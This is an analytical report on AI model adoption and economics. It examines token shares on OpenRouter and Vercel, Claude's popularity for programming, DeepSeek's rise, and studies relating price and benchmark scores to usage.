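Demand for chips didn't fall. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper tokens probably contributed to this growth by encouraging people to use more of them, although new reasoning models and agents also needed more tokens per task.

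American companies released more open-weight models after R1, including OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025. Taboga sees this partly as a response to Chinese competition. But Google's open Gemma series is older than R1, so American companies also had other reasons to publish weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation. Taboga describes the claim as contested. Guo and colleagues had earlier denied deliberately adding text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of V3's main training, but acknowledged that some web pages in their data contained many answers written by those models.

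### From R1 to V4.1 Flash

R1's fame didn't quickly change which models developers used on OpenRouter. In the week of its release, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 64 percent of the tokens, by Taboga's estimate. A year later they still had 62 percent. Their share fell to 23 percent by July 2026, although their token volume had grown almost 40-fold since R1's release.

Low prices and open weights were therefore not enough to cause a rapid shift in 2025. The growth of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, may explain why the shift came later. A small saving per token matters more when a customer's software makes hundreds of requests for each task. By spring 2026, agents accounted for 59 percent of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter, according to Endigest's *AI Gateway production index*. That was double their share six months earlier.

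DeepSeek's lead on OpenRouter grew quickly in the second half of 2026. The figures below come from TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash tops OpenRouter weekly ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens* (2026), OpenRouter, Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), Yicai Global and Liu.

| Week in 2026 | DeepSeek's most used model | Tokens | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July–2 August | V4 Flash | 7.22 trillion | 1 |
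| 31 August–6 September | V4 Flash 0731 | 12.4 trillion | 4 |
| 5–11 October | V4.1 Flash | 41 trillion | 1 |
| 16–22 November | V4.1 Flash 1017 | 65 trillion | 1 |
| 23–29 November | V4.1 Flash 1017 | 100 trillion | 1 |

OpenRouter ranks each version separately. In the September week, V4 Flash 0731 and an older version together had 17.6 trillion tokens, more than the 14.7 trillion of the top-ranked model, Tencent's Hy4 preview.

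Claude Opus 5.5 ranked eighth in the October week, with 5.02 trillion tokens, although its volume had doubled in a week. In the last week of November it ranked sixth, and V4.1 Flash 1017 had more tokens than the other nine models in the top ten combined.

DeepSeek's most used model was far from the best open-weight model. It scored 32 on the Intelligence Index in October, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by only about three months. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked eighth on OpenRouter in late November, so neither open weights nor a high score can explain DeepSeek's lead.

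DeepSeek's own models provide a closer comparison. In late May, V4 Pro scored 45.27 on an older version of the index, the highest of any open-weight model (Tunguz, 2026, *Model release exhaustion*). In early September, two versions of V4 Flash were among OpenRouter's ten most used models, but V4 Pro was not. Both models have the same developer and open weights, so V4 Flash's lower price probably explains the difference in use, though some customers may also have wanted faster answers.

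DeepSeek raised the prices of its latest flagship models significantly in mid-August, as Chu reports in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, but use of its models kept growing. Price may still have mattered, because a model can still be cheap after a large increase, and Chu doesn't give the new prices or make clear whether they applied to the Flash models.

### Many tokens, little revenue

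Vercel publishes both token and spending figures, and open-weight models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the July figures from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

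| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The August shares imply that the average token from a closed model cost almost eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. Anthropic alone received 64 percent of spending that month. In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that open-weight models' share of tokens had passed 70 percent.

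DeepSeek earned especially little for its volume. V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of Vercel's tokens in July at a sixteenth of the average price, so it accounted for only about 1 percent of spending. Most of the growth in spending on open-weight models went to Moonshot and Zhipu, whose newest models cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's. On OpenRouter in November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro received 10.1 percent of spending on writing code, about twice as much as V4.1 Flash 1017, according to Liu.

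Vercel's figures suggest that DeepSeek mostly replaced other cheap models. Vercel concludes that customers first decide how capable a model they need and then compare prices, so DeepSeek and Claude Opus "were never competing". This is too strong, since Taboga mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from 24.0 to 10.7 percent in July. Total volume grew by 59 percent, so Google's volume must have fallen by about 29 percent. Customers were therefore replacing Google's models, not just adding new work elsewhere. In personal assistants, Google lost more than half its share, mostly to DeepSeek.

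Vercel's spending figures are estimates based on list prices, so they ignore discounts. Its July open-weight figures count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, which leaves out open models from companies such as Alibaba and OpenAI.

### Who the token counts represent

A few heavy users can account for much of a platform's volume. In June, open-weight models processed 29 percent of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used one, according to Constellation Research. Agents add to this effect because requests in which a model uses a software tool take 2.6 times as many tokens as ordinary chat, according to Endigest.

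Free offers also raise usage counts. Two of OpenRouter's ten most used models in early September were free versions of models from MiniMax and Nvidia. But free offers can't fully explain DeepSeek's lead, because V4.1 Flash 1017 also ranked sixth in spending on writing code.

Customers of OpenRouter and Vercel can switch models unusually easily. On Vercel, switching means changing one line of code, and *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models there have a half-life of six weeks. Large companies seem to have adopted open-weight models later. At the data company Databricks, these models accounted for 7.3 percent of business customers' tokens in July, about a fifth of their share at Vercel. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that this had risen to 30.9 percent by November.

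Spending data from American businesses show a smaller change. Among companies that paid for AI through the finance firm Ramp, 6.1 percent paid for platforms that host open-weight models in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). These figures count companies, so a firm that moves most of its work to a cheap model counts the same as one that only tries it.

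Some organisations can't use DeepSeek's service, however low its price. Australia banned the company's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government followed with a similar restriction in July. Elsewhere, companies worried about privacy can run the model on their own machines. The token counts from OpenRouter and Vercel don't include this private use. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) describes all existing measurements of open-model adoption as "incredibly imprecise".

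## Claude for programming: heavy use at a high price

In spring 2025, developers on OpenRouter used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and Gemini cost $1.25. Claude also scored lower on Aider Polyglot, a well-known set of programming exercises in several languages, with 60.4 percent to Gemini's 72.9 percent. Claude was a closed model, so neither a low price nor open weights can explain its popularity.

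The example comes from Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), but other data also show Claude's lead in programming. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers that summer and found that Claude had 42 percent of the use for writing code, compared with OpenAI's 21 percent. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result. Claude's share was even larger in OpenRouter's own records, however, at more than 60 percent of spending on programming from May to mid-November 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Their chart leaves out xAI, which gave its coding model away for part of that time.

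### Three releases in early 2025

Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, collected OpenRouter's daily token counts for 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025. In that period, the platform grew from about 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens a day. Daily spending grew more slowly, from about $85,000 to just over $200,000, so the average price per million tokens fell from about $1.70 to $0.80. Fradkin used April 2025 prices throughout, so customers must have shifted towards cheaper models or cheaper kinds of tokens. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled more input text per day, on average, than any other model.

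To find out where a new model's users come from, Fradkin looked at what happened to similar models after three releases.

| New model | Release in 2025 | Use of similar models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February | no visible drop |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell; DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did not |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | no visible drop |

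Use of all three rose quickly, then levelled off within a few weeks. Only the Claude release clearly took use away from an existing model, its own predecessor.

Fradkin concludes that models differ both vertically and horizontally. A difference is vertical if everyone agrees which product is better, and horizontal if people would choose differently even at the same price. If models differed only vertically, the best model at each price would take its rivals' customers. The releases didn't have that effect, so Fradkin argues that customers also wanted different things from their models.

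The platform's rapid growth weakens this argument because it could have hidden some switching. Suppose a new model reaches 20 billion tokens a day while a rival stays at 6 billion. If the rival would otherwise have grown to 8 billion, it lost 2 billion tokens a day to the new model, a tenth of the new model's volume, but a chart of the rival's use would be flat. Fradkin's charts are good evidence that use of rival models didn't collapse, but they can't rule out losses of this size.

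Fradkin also found that popular apps used several models at once. The two largest apps in the data were the programming tools Cline and Roo Code, with 315 billion and 232 billion tokens in a week. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model in both and Gemini 2.5 Pro was second, but DeepSeek's models, the older Claude and an early version of GPT-4.1 also had substantial use. Cline's users as a group didn't settle on one model, though the totals would look the same if each developer always used a single favourite.

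Claude led Gemini in use partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro had been out for less than three weeks when the data ended, and Google at first limited how many requests developers could send. The gap in scores may also have been smaller for developers who turned on Claude's optional thinking mode, since Claude scored 60.4 percent without it, while Gemini reasoned before answering.

### When a dearer model is worth its price

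A developer who uses a model also pays for its failures, in time spent finding and fixing mistakes. If $c$ is the cost of a request, $p$ the chance that the answer works and $t$ the value of the time lost when it doesn't, Claude is the cheaper choice overall when:

$$(p_{\text{Claude}} - p_{\text{Gemini}}) \times t > c_{\text{Claude}} - c_{\text{Gemini}}$$

Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens. At spring 2025 prices, that much input cost 6 cents with Claude and 2.5 cents with Gemini, a difference of 3.5 cents excluding output. If a failure wastes $5 worth of a developer's time, Claude needs to succeed only 0.7 percentage points more often to make up for that difference.

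This explains why developers might ignore the price difference, but not why they would choose Claude. Claude's success rate on Aider Polyglot was 12.5 percentage points lower. Paying more for it made sense only if Claude did better on the developers' own work than on that test, or if they valued something else about it.

### Three kinds of coding test, and Arena

SWE-bench Verified is closer to a programmer's daily work than Aider Polyglot. It has 500 problems that people reported in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's files, and must find the relevant code and change it. A solution counts only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the other tests still pass.

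Guo and colleagues included an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the tables of their paper on DeepSeek's R1. These are the scores from January 2025 on three coding tests:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 50.8% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (exercises) | 45.3% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 38.9% | 63.4% | 65.9% |

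Claude was far behind on the competition problems in LiveCodeBench and slightly ahead on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Its lead over R1 on SWE-bench Verified was only eight problems, and the developers may not have run the test in the same way. But a buyer who looked only at LiveCodeBench would have ruled Claude out, even though all three models scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

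Claude wasn't among the three models tied for first in Arena's style-corrected ranking in late January 2025 either. Arena's voters judge answers on any subject, usually just by reading them, so they can't easily tell whether a change to a large program would break something else, which SWE-bench Verified checks.

General rankings and short coding exercises were therefore poor guides to programming work in early 2025, but Claude nearly tied with the best models on the test most like that work. That result makes Claude's popularity less surprising, but it can't explain a lead as large as the one in Menlo's survey. Developers may have valued qualities that none of these tests measured, such as following instructions over a long session. Fradkin suggests "vibes", branding and better integration with particular coding tools as possible explanations.

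A high score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't guarantee that people will like a model. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note from the second quarter, says that Claude Opus 4.8 led the test in independent evaluations. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists Opus 4.8 among the Claude models that people disliked.

### Which users stayed

Aubakirova and colleagues measured how long OpenRouter's customers kept using a model. They grouped people by the month in which they first used it and calculated:

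$$\text{retention in month } k = \frac{\text{members of the group who used the model in month } k}{\text{all members of the group}}$$

If 1,000 people first used a model in May and 400 of them used it in October, retention in month five is 40 percent. Someone who stopped in August and came back in October counts as retained.

Most groups of new users shrank quickly. The exceptions included people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. About 40 percent of each group were still active in month five, a much larger share than in later groups. People left Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick at the same high rate regardless of when they started. Gemini 2.0 Flash was still one of the most used models on the platform in early 2025, so a model can process a lot of text without keeping its users for long.

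The researchers call the pattern the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella. In their account, customers try each new model on tasks that no existing model can do well enough. When one works, they build their software and habits around it and have little reason to switch. Later models may be just as good, but these customers have already solved their problem.

This is plausible for programming, where Claude 4 Sonnet may have been the first model reliable enough for some long tasks. But the researchers couldn't read any prompts or answers, so they don't know which tasks the loyal users had or whether other models had failed at them. They infer a breakthrough from the high retention and then use it to explain that retention.

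Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a poor fit for the account. OpenRouter had offered a trial version since the spring, so the June group probably included people who already knew they liked it. They would stay longer than newcomers even if the model solved no new problems. Something similar could be true of Claude 4 Sonnet, whose first users may have come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just as that model's users had come from Claude 3.5.

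Another possibility is that people who try a model in its first weeks are mostly professional developers who use AI every day, while later groups include more casual users. The early users of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick left quickly, which suggests this isn't the full explanation. However, a cheap model may attract different early users than an expensive one.

Habit may also keep people with a model after it loses its advantage. Anthropic released Claude 4.5 Sonnet at the end of September 2025, and it quickly gained users. The May group's fifth month was October, so some of the 40 percent were still using the older model when a newer Claude was available. They may not have wanted to retest their software.

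The DeepSeek results suggest that at least some customers could switch models easily. Several groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again, so people left, presumably tried something else, and returned. Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek suited these users' work best, though a change in price or a free offer could also have brought them back.

### Loyalty or lock-in

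Surveys also found that businesses seldom changed supplier. In Menlo's July 2025 survey, 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same company in the past year, 23 percent had not changed models, and 11 percent had switched to another company. Fradkin saw the same pattern when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5.

PitchBook attributes such loyalty to the difficulty of switching. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months. But companies build Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems that test their software, release it and check that it follows the rules, so replacing Claude Code takes much more than changing the model's name.

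Switching costs can't explain how Claude first won these customers, because they favored OpenAI, which had the early lead. According to Menlo's 2024 report, which Willison (2024) quotes, OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50 to 34 percent in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 24 percent. Menlo attributes part of this to companies that moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available.

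Price was about as common a reason as performance for switching models in Menlo's 2024 survey. Among organisations that had moved to a new model, 46 percent mentioned security and safety, 44 percent price, 42 percent performance and 41 percent additional abilities. Respondents could evidently give several reasons. Menlo's 2025 conclusion that businesses switch "for performance, not price" therefore looks too simple.

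Claude probably attracted programmers because it was good at their work, and kept them partly because switching would have meant changing their tools and habits. Since 2025 Anthropic has also sold much of Claude's programming use through Claude Code, so some people now choose a programming product and get the model with it, as ChatGPT's users do.

### Business spending in 2025 and 2026

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published in November, estimates that by 2026 Anthropic was receiving more than half of what businesses spent on access to models through an API, which lets a company's software send requests directly to a model.

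| Developer | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

The report draws on a survey of almost 400 American business decision-makers, conducted from 8 to 26 September 2026, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). The polling company Morning Consult ran the survey, which reduces the risk that Menlo picked favourable respondents. But Menlo estimated spending from the results, and it has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

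A rival investor, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), got a different result. Its survey, which looked ahead to 2026, found that OpenAI still received about 56 percent of business spending on AI models, and that 44 percent of large companies used Anthropic's models in their regular operations. a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each firm's survey put a company it partly owned in first place. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since Menlo's table leaves out subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT, where OpenAI is strong. Both surveys found that Anthropic was gaining share.

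Programming was the largest use that businesses paid for. Menlo estimates that businesses were spending $34 billion a year on coding products by September 2026. AI developers' own coding tools, such as Claude Code, accounted for $24 billion of this, up from $1 billion a year earlier. Spending on other companies' coding products also grew, to $10 billion, and many of these companies buy access to Claude or its rivals.

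The market looked very different when measured by tokens. In the week of 26 October 2026, Chinese models took four of the top five places on OpenRouter, as 吕 (2026) reported in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国*.

### Anthropic's revenue and its rank

Anthropic's share-sale filings are better evidence of its revenue than any survey, because a company faces legal penalties for misstating its results to investors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.38 billion a year earlier. The quarterly figures were unaudited and cover everything Anthropic sells, not just programming.

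Much of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Its income also depends on a few large buyers, with the five biggest customers supplying about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Nearly half of all revenue came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where a company can buy Claude from a supplier it already uses. That convenience may have won Anthropic some customers regardless of its models' benchmark scores.

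News reports often quote a higher figure, the run rate, which was $81 billion on 31 October. Anthropic calculates it by scaling up the last 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges to a full year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company has verified the figure. Four times the third quarter's revenue is about $68 billion. The run rate is higher mainly because it reflects more recent sales and the company is growing. It would overstate the coming year's income if customers cut back.

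Growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose by $5.4 billion after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Claude was weaker in practice than its rivals and OpenAI's Astra impressed users, but also mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer. If weaker models were the cause, quality still mattered to customers who already used Claude. Since sales kept rising, lock-in may have protected Anthropic's existing revenue without bringing in new work as fast as before.

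On 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic also had the largest share of business API spending in Menlo's estimates, but the ranking can't have caused that share, because Menlo's survey had ended a month earlier. In spring 2025, by contrast, Claude was heavily used even though other models scored higher on Aider.

Cheaper models may still limit what Anthropic can charge. In October, Kharazian, an economist at the finance firm Ramp, argued that capable low-cost models were pushing down business spending on AI and threatening the growth of both Anthropic and OpenAI (*AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, 2026). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers reached a new peak in October but grew by only 1.65 percent from September.

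## Does benchmark score predict use across the whole market?

Claude's lead in programming, like the earlier cases, is one success among hundreds of models, but studies of the whole market can include the failures too. Data from 2025 suggest that among models with the same price, those with higher scores were used more, though customers also favoured closed models for reasons that neither scores nor prices explain. An analysis from November 2026 found no relation between score and use, but it covered only 26 models, all popular.

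### Cheap open models with a small share

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combines OpenRouter's token counts and prices from May to September 2025 with scores from Artificial Analysis and Arena. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens and earned about 96 percent of the revenue, calculated from list prices. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million and DeepSeek's $76,000.

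Weighted by use, open models' average score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, was 89.6 percent of the closed models' average. A ratio like this can make a gap look smaller than it is. If a closed model gets 80 percent of the questions right and an open one gets 72 percent, the open model has 90 percent of the closed model's score but makes 40 percent more mistakes. The average time open models took to match the best closed model on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025.

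Nagle and Yue give two different ratios for the prices of closed and open models. Their abstract says that closed models cost six times as much on average, based on weekly comparisons between May and September in which open models cost an average of 15.66 percent as much as closed ones. But the average prices they report for summer 2025 are $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, which makes closed models eight times as expensive. The different periods and ways of averaging probably account for the gap.

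Competition between hosts helps explain why open models were so cheap. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

### What a higher score was worth

Nagle and Yue used a regression to test whether price and scores explained the low use of open models. A regression estimates how use changes with one factor while the others stay the same. One version covered 127 models in July 2025:

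$$\ln(\text{tokens}) = b_0 + b_1 \ln(\text{price}) + b_2\,\text{open} + c_1 s_1 + c_2 s_2 + c_3 s_3 + c_4 s_4$$

Each $s$ is a model's score on one of four benchmarks, in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient $b_2$ measures the difference between open and closed models. Across several versions of the calculation, open models had 63 to 88 percent fewer tokens than closed models with the same price and scores.

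The results also show how use varied with score, although that wasn't the researchers' main interest. The four benchmark coefficients add up to 1.58, so a model one standard deviation better on all four tests would have $e^{1.58}$, or almost five, times as many tokens as another model with the same price and openness. Replacing the four benchmarks with Arena ratings, for 98 models, gives almost the same factor.

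The separate coefficients are much less reliable than their sum, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, and the regression can't cleanly separate the tests' effects. One coefficient implies that better scores in competition mathematics go with less use. Nagle and Yue also warn that the regression doesn't prove cause and effect, since a famous developer may have both high scores and many customers. Price, openness and the four scores together explained only 36 percent of the variation in use. Still, two different sets of scores lead to nearly the same result, which is good evidence that score and use were related in 2025.

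### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper than a given closed model and better on a benchmark. On average, they found one for 92 percent of closed models. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B cost $0.18 per million tokens and scored 75 percent on GPQA. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 and scored 67 percent, but was used far more.

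The researchers multiplied each replaceable model's tokens by the difference in price. The savings came to between 57 and 80 percent of spending, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose the replacement. They applied the middle figure to the whole market:

$$\$35.1 \text{ billion} \times 0.706 = \$24.8 \text{ billion}$$

The market estimate is the weakest part. It starts from Menlo Ventures' figures for business spending on model access, which Nagle and Yue read as $3.5 billion in all of 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. They assumed exponential growth, which for these figures means spending grew tenfold each year. At that rate, businesses would spend another $26.7 billion in the second half of 2025. Straight-line growth also fits the two figures, and would put the year's total at $21.2 billion and the savings at about $15 billion.

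*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes Menlo's figures differently, as spending at the start of 2025 and by the middle of the year. If both are annual rates and growth is exponential, spending for 2025 would be only about $9.5 billion, and the savings less than $7 billion.

The calculation also assumes that an open model needs the same number of tokens for the same job, but some need many more. According to Taboga, Kimi K3 used about 130 million output tokens to complete the Intelligence Index in July 2026, while the median model used about 63 million. Citing an interview with Nagle, Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the estimate also leaves out switching costs.

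The most important assumption is that the benchmarks measured what customers needed. Anthropic took about 62 percent of the revenue among OpenRouter's ten largest developers in the September week, so the supposed saving depends heavily on replacing Claude. Nagle and Yue count Claude Sonnet 4 as replaceable because open models beat it on tests of science, general knowledge or competition programming, or in Arena's votes. None of these measures how well a model repairs real software, the kind of work on which earlier Claude models compared best. If programmers were right to prefer Claude, much of the $24.8 billion could not have been saved.

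Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may value things their data don't include, such as a supplier that accepts legal responsibility. They also heard from companies that wrongly believed an open model would expose their data to competitors. The study can't show how much of the low use of open models came from good reasons rather than mistakes like this.

### How companies divided their work

Fradkin's earlier study had only OpenRouter data. Demirer and colleagues' study replaces it and adds records of individual companies' model use from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It also found that open models were about 87 percent cheaper at the same Intelligence Index score.

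Use on OpenRouter moved towards higher-scoring models during 2025. In January, half of all tokens went through models that scored at least 30 on the version of the index in use then. By December, half went through models that scored at least 44. But about 90 percent of tokens in December still went through models that scored 60 or less, while the best model scored above 70.

Part of the reason is that different jobs need different levels of ability. The models used for programming had an average score of 51, weighted by use, compared with 32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher in search results). A customer with simple texts to translate has little reason to pay for a model that is better at science.

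Which models were popular also changed quickly. The ten most used models of December 2025 handled about 60 percent of OpenRouter's tokens that month and about 30 percent in September. None of them existed in February.

Individual companies switched between models less than this suggests. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of Azure's business customers used only one model in a given month. Most of the rest sent more than 90 percent of their tokens to one model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that companies were mostly trying out the other models instead of using each for a different task. Such a company may look at many scores but make only one important choice of model, then keep to it for months.

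The Azure records also contain a clear case of a better model taking customers from older ones. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of companies using each of the two most popular existing models immediately fell steeply. But most of the models people used on Azure were OpenAI's, so this example provides little evidence about competition between developers.

### Why estimates of price elasticity differ

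Studies of OpenRouter disagree widely about how much price affects use. Aubakirova and colleagues plotted models' use against what customers paid per token and found that a 10 percent lower price went with 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. That is a price elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07, ignoring the minus sign. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.11, which means a 10 percent price cut would raise use by about 12 percent.

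The lower estimate comes from comparing different models, and better models tend to cost more. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as the small model Qwen 2 7B and was used about 9,000 times as much. Claude's quality supported both its high price and its heavy use, so a comparison that ignores quality makes price look unimportant.

Suppose a weak model costs $1 per million tokens, a strong one costs $2, and each handles 10 trillion tokens. Comparing the two suggests that price has no effect on use. But if the strong model's price fell to $1, its use might double, because customers could get the better model for the same money. Following one model over time reveals this effect because its quality stays the same while its price changes.

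Demirer and colleagues came close to this by comparing companies that hosted the same open model at different prices. The table shows how their estimate changed as they removed other differences.

| What they compared | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| All offers, with no allowance for which model it was | 0.55 |
| Offers of the same model by different hosts | 1.08 |
| The same, allowing for lasting differences between hosts | 1.11 |

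Nagle and Yue's regressions show a similar change. They estimated an elasticity of 0.58 without benchmark scores and 1.09 with all of them, though the second regression included far fewer models.

An elasticity of 1.11 between hosts doesn't measure how much use DeepSeek would gain by lowering its prices. If one of ten hosts cuts its price for a DeepSeek model, much of that host's new traffic may come from the other nine, and total use of the model may hardly change. OpenRouter's software also sends more requests to cheaper hosts unless the customer chooses a host, so some of the response to price was automatic.

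For the same reason, demand should be less elastic across the whole market than between hosts. A price cut raises total spending only if elasticity is above one, so Demirer and colleagues doubt that lower prices increased total spending in the short run. Their estimate of the elasticity between hosts is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

Neither study measured how a model's use changes when its own price changes and its rivals' prices don't. Closed models provide little evidence on this because their prices rarely change. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in only 0.9 percent of weekly observations for closed models, compared with 10.5 percent for open ones.

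### A regression that found no relation

The Stochastic Parrot's *Smartest isn't most used* (2026), an automated analysis dated 2 November, compared Intelligence Index scores directly with use on OpenRouter. It started with 36 models that had a score and kept the 26 that were among the platform's 50 most used on at least one day between 3 October and 1 November. The fitted line was:

$$\log_{10}(\text{tokens}) = b_0 - 0.0065 \times \text{score}$$

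By this formula, a model that scores ten points higher has 14 percent fewer tokens. But the 95 percent interval for the slope runs from −0.0303 to 0.0173, so a ten-point lead could mean anywhere from half as many tokens to 49 percent more.

The Stochastic Parrot concludes that a model's score doesn't predict its use, but the data support only the weaker conclusion that 26 models are too few to show a relation. Adjusting for price made the slope positive, at 0.0098, and widened the interval further. A ten-point lead could then go with anything from 54 percent fewer tokens to more than three times as many.

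The data also have a serious gap. The analysis lists GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as the most used model, with 55.1 trillion tokens in 30 days. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion in the week of 5 to 11 October, and OpenRouter's ranking shows another 17.4 trillion in one week later that month, not counting the model's October update. Those two weeks alone exceed GLM-5.3-Flash's 30-day total, so the analysis must have left DeepSeek V4.1 Flash out or counted it wrongly. The program may have failed to match the model's name in the two sets of data.

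Adding the DeepSeek model would probably not change the slope much. The October update scored 32 on the index, close to the sample's median of 31.1, and a point near the middle of the range has little effect on the slope. The omission is mainly a reason to trust the rest of the data less.

The scores are also a problem because each model has just one, from one reasoning setting, while its token count includes customers who chose other settings. The analysis uses Opus 5.5's score at maximum effort, 58.4, but Kimi K3's score at low effort, 17.4, which puts Kimi K3 last. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting. Errors like these tend to flatten a fitted line, even when score and use are related.

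### How a sample of popular models can hide a relation

Leaving out unpopular models can also flatten the line. In this invented example, nine models score 20, 40 or 60, and their use is measured in trillions of tokens.

| Score | Use of the three models | Average of all three | Average of those with at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1, 2, 12 | 5 | 12 |
| 40 | 3, 10, 14 | 9 | 12 |
| 60 | 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 12 |

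Across all nine models, average use rises with benchmark score, from 5 to 12 trillion tokens. Among the six models with at least 10 trillion tokens of use, the average is 12 trillion at every score, so score does not predict use within that group.

This happens because a weak model needs some other advantage to become popular. The model with a score of 20 and 12 trillion tokens might be extremely cheap. The popular group leaves out the two ordinary weak models, which show how little use a low score usually brings. It keeps all the strong models, including the one with no special advantage.

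The Stochastic Parrot acknowledges that its result applies only to models that already have substantial use. Nagle and Yue raise the same problem with their own data, since testing firms seldom test little-used models. They argue that these gaps led them to underestimate the effect of performance. Demirer and colleagues could find Intelligence Index scores for only 48.9 percent of the models on OpenRouter, though those models handled 87.2 percent of the tokens. This coverage is enough to describe where most use goes, but it omits many of the little-used models that would show whether low scores keep customers away.

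### From a closed majority to an open one

Closed models lost their majority on OpenRouter within months of Nagle and Yue's paper. By Taboga's estimate, the four leading American developers' closed models fell from a 62 percent share in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. Use of these models almost tripled in that time, but other models accounted for 83 percent of the platform's growth. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* attributes more than half of OpenRouter's use in mid-2026 to Chinese open-source developers.

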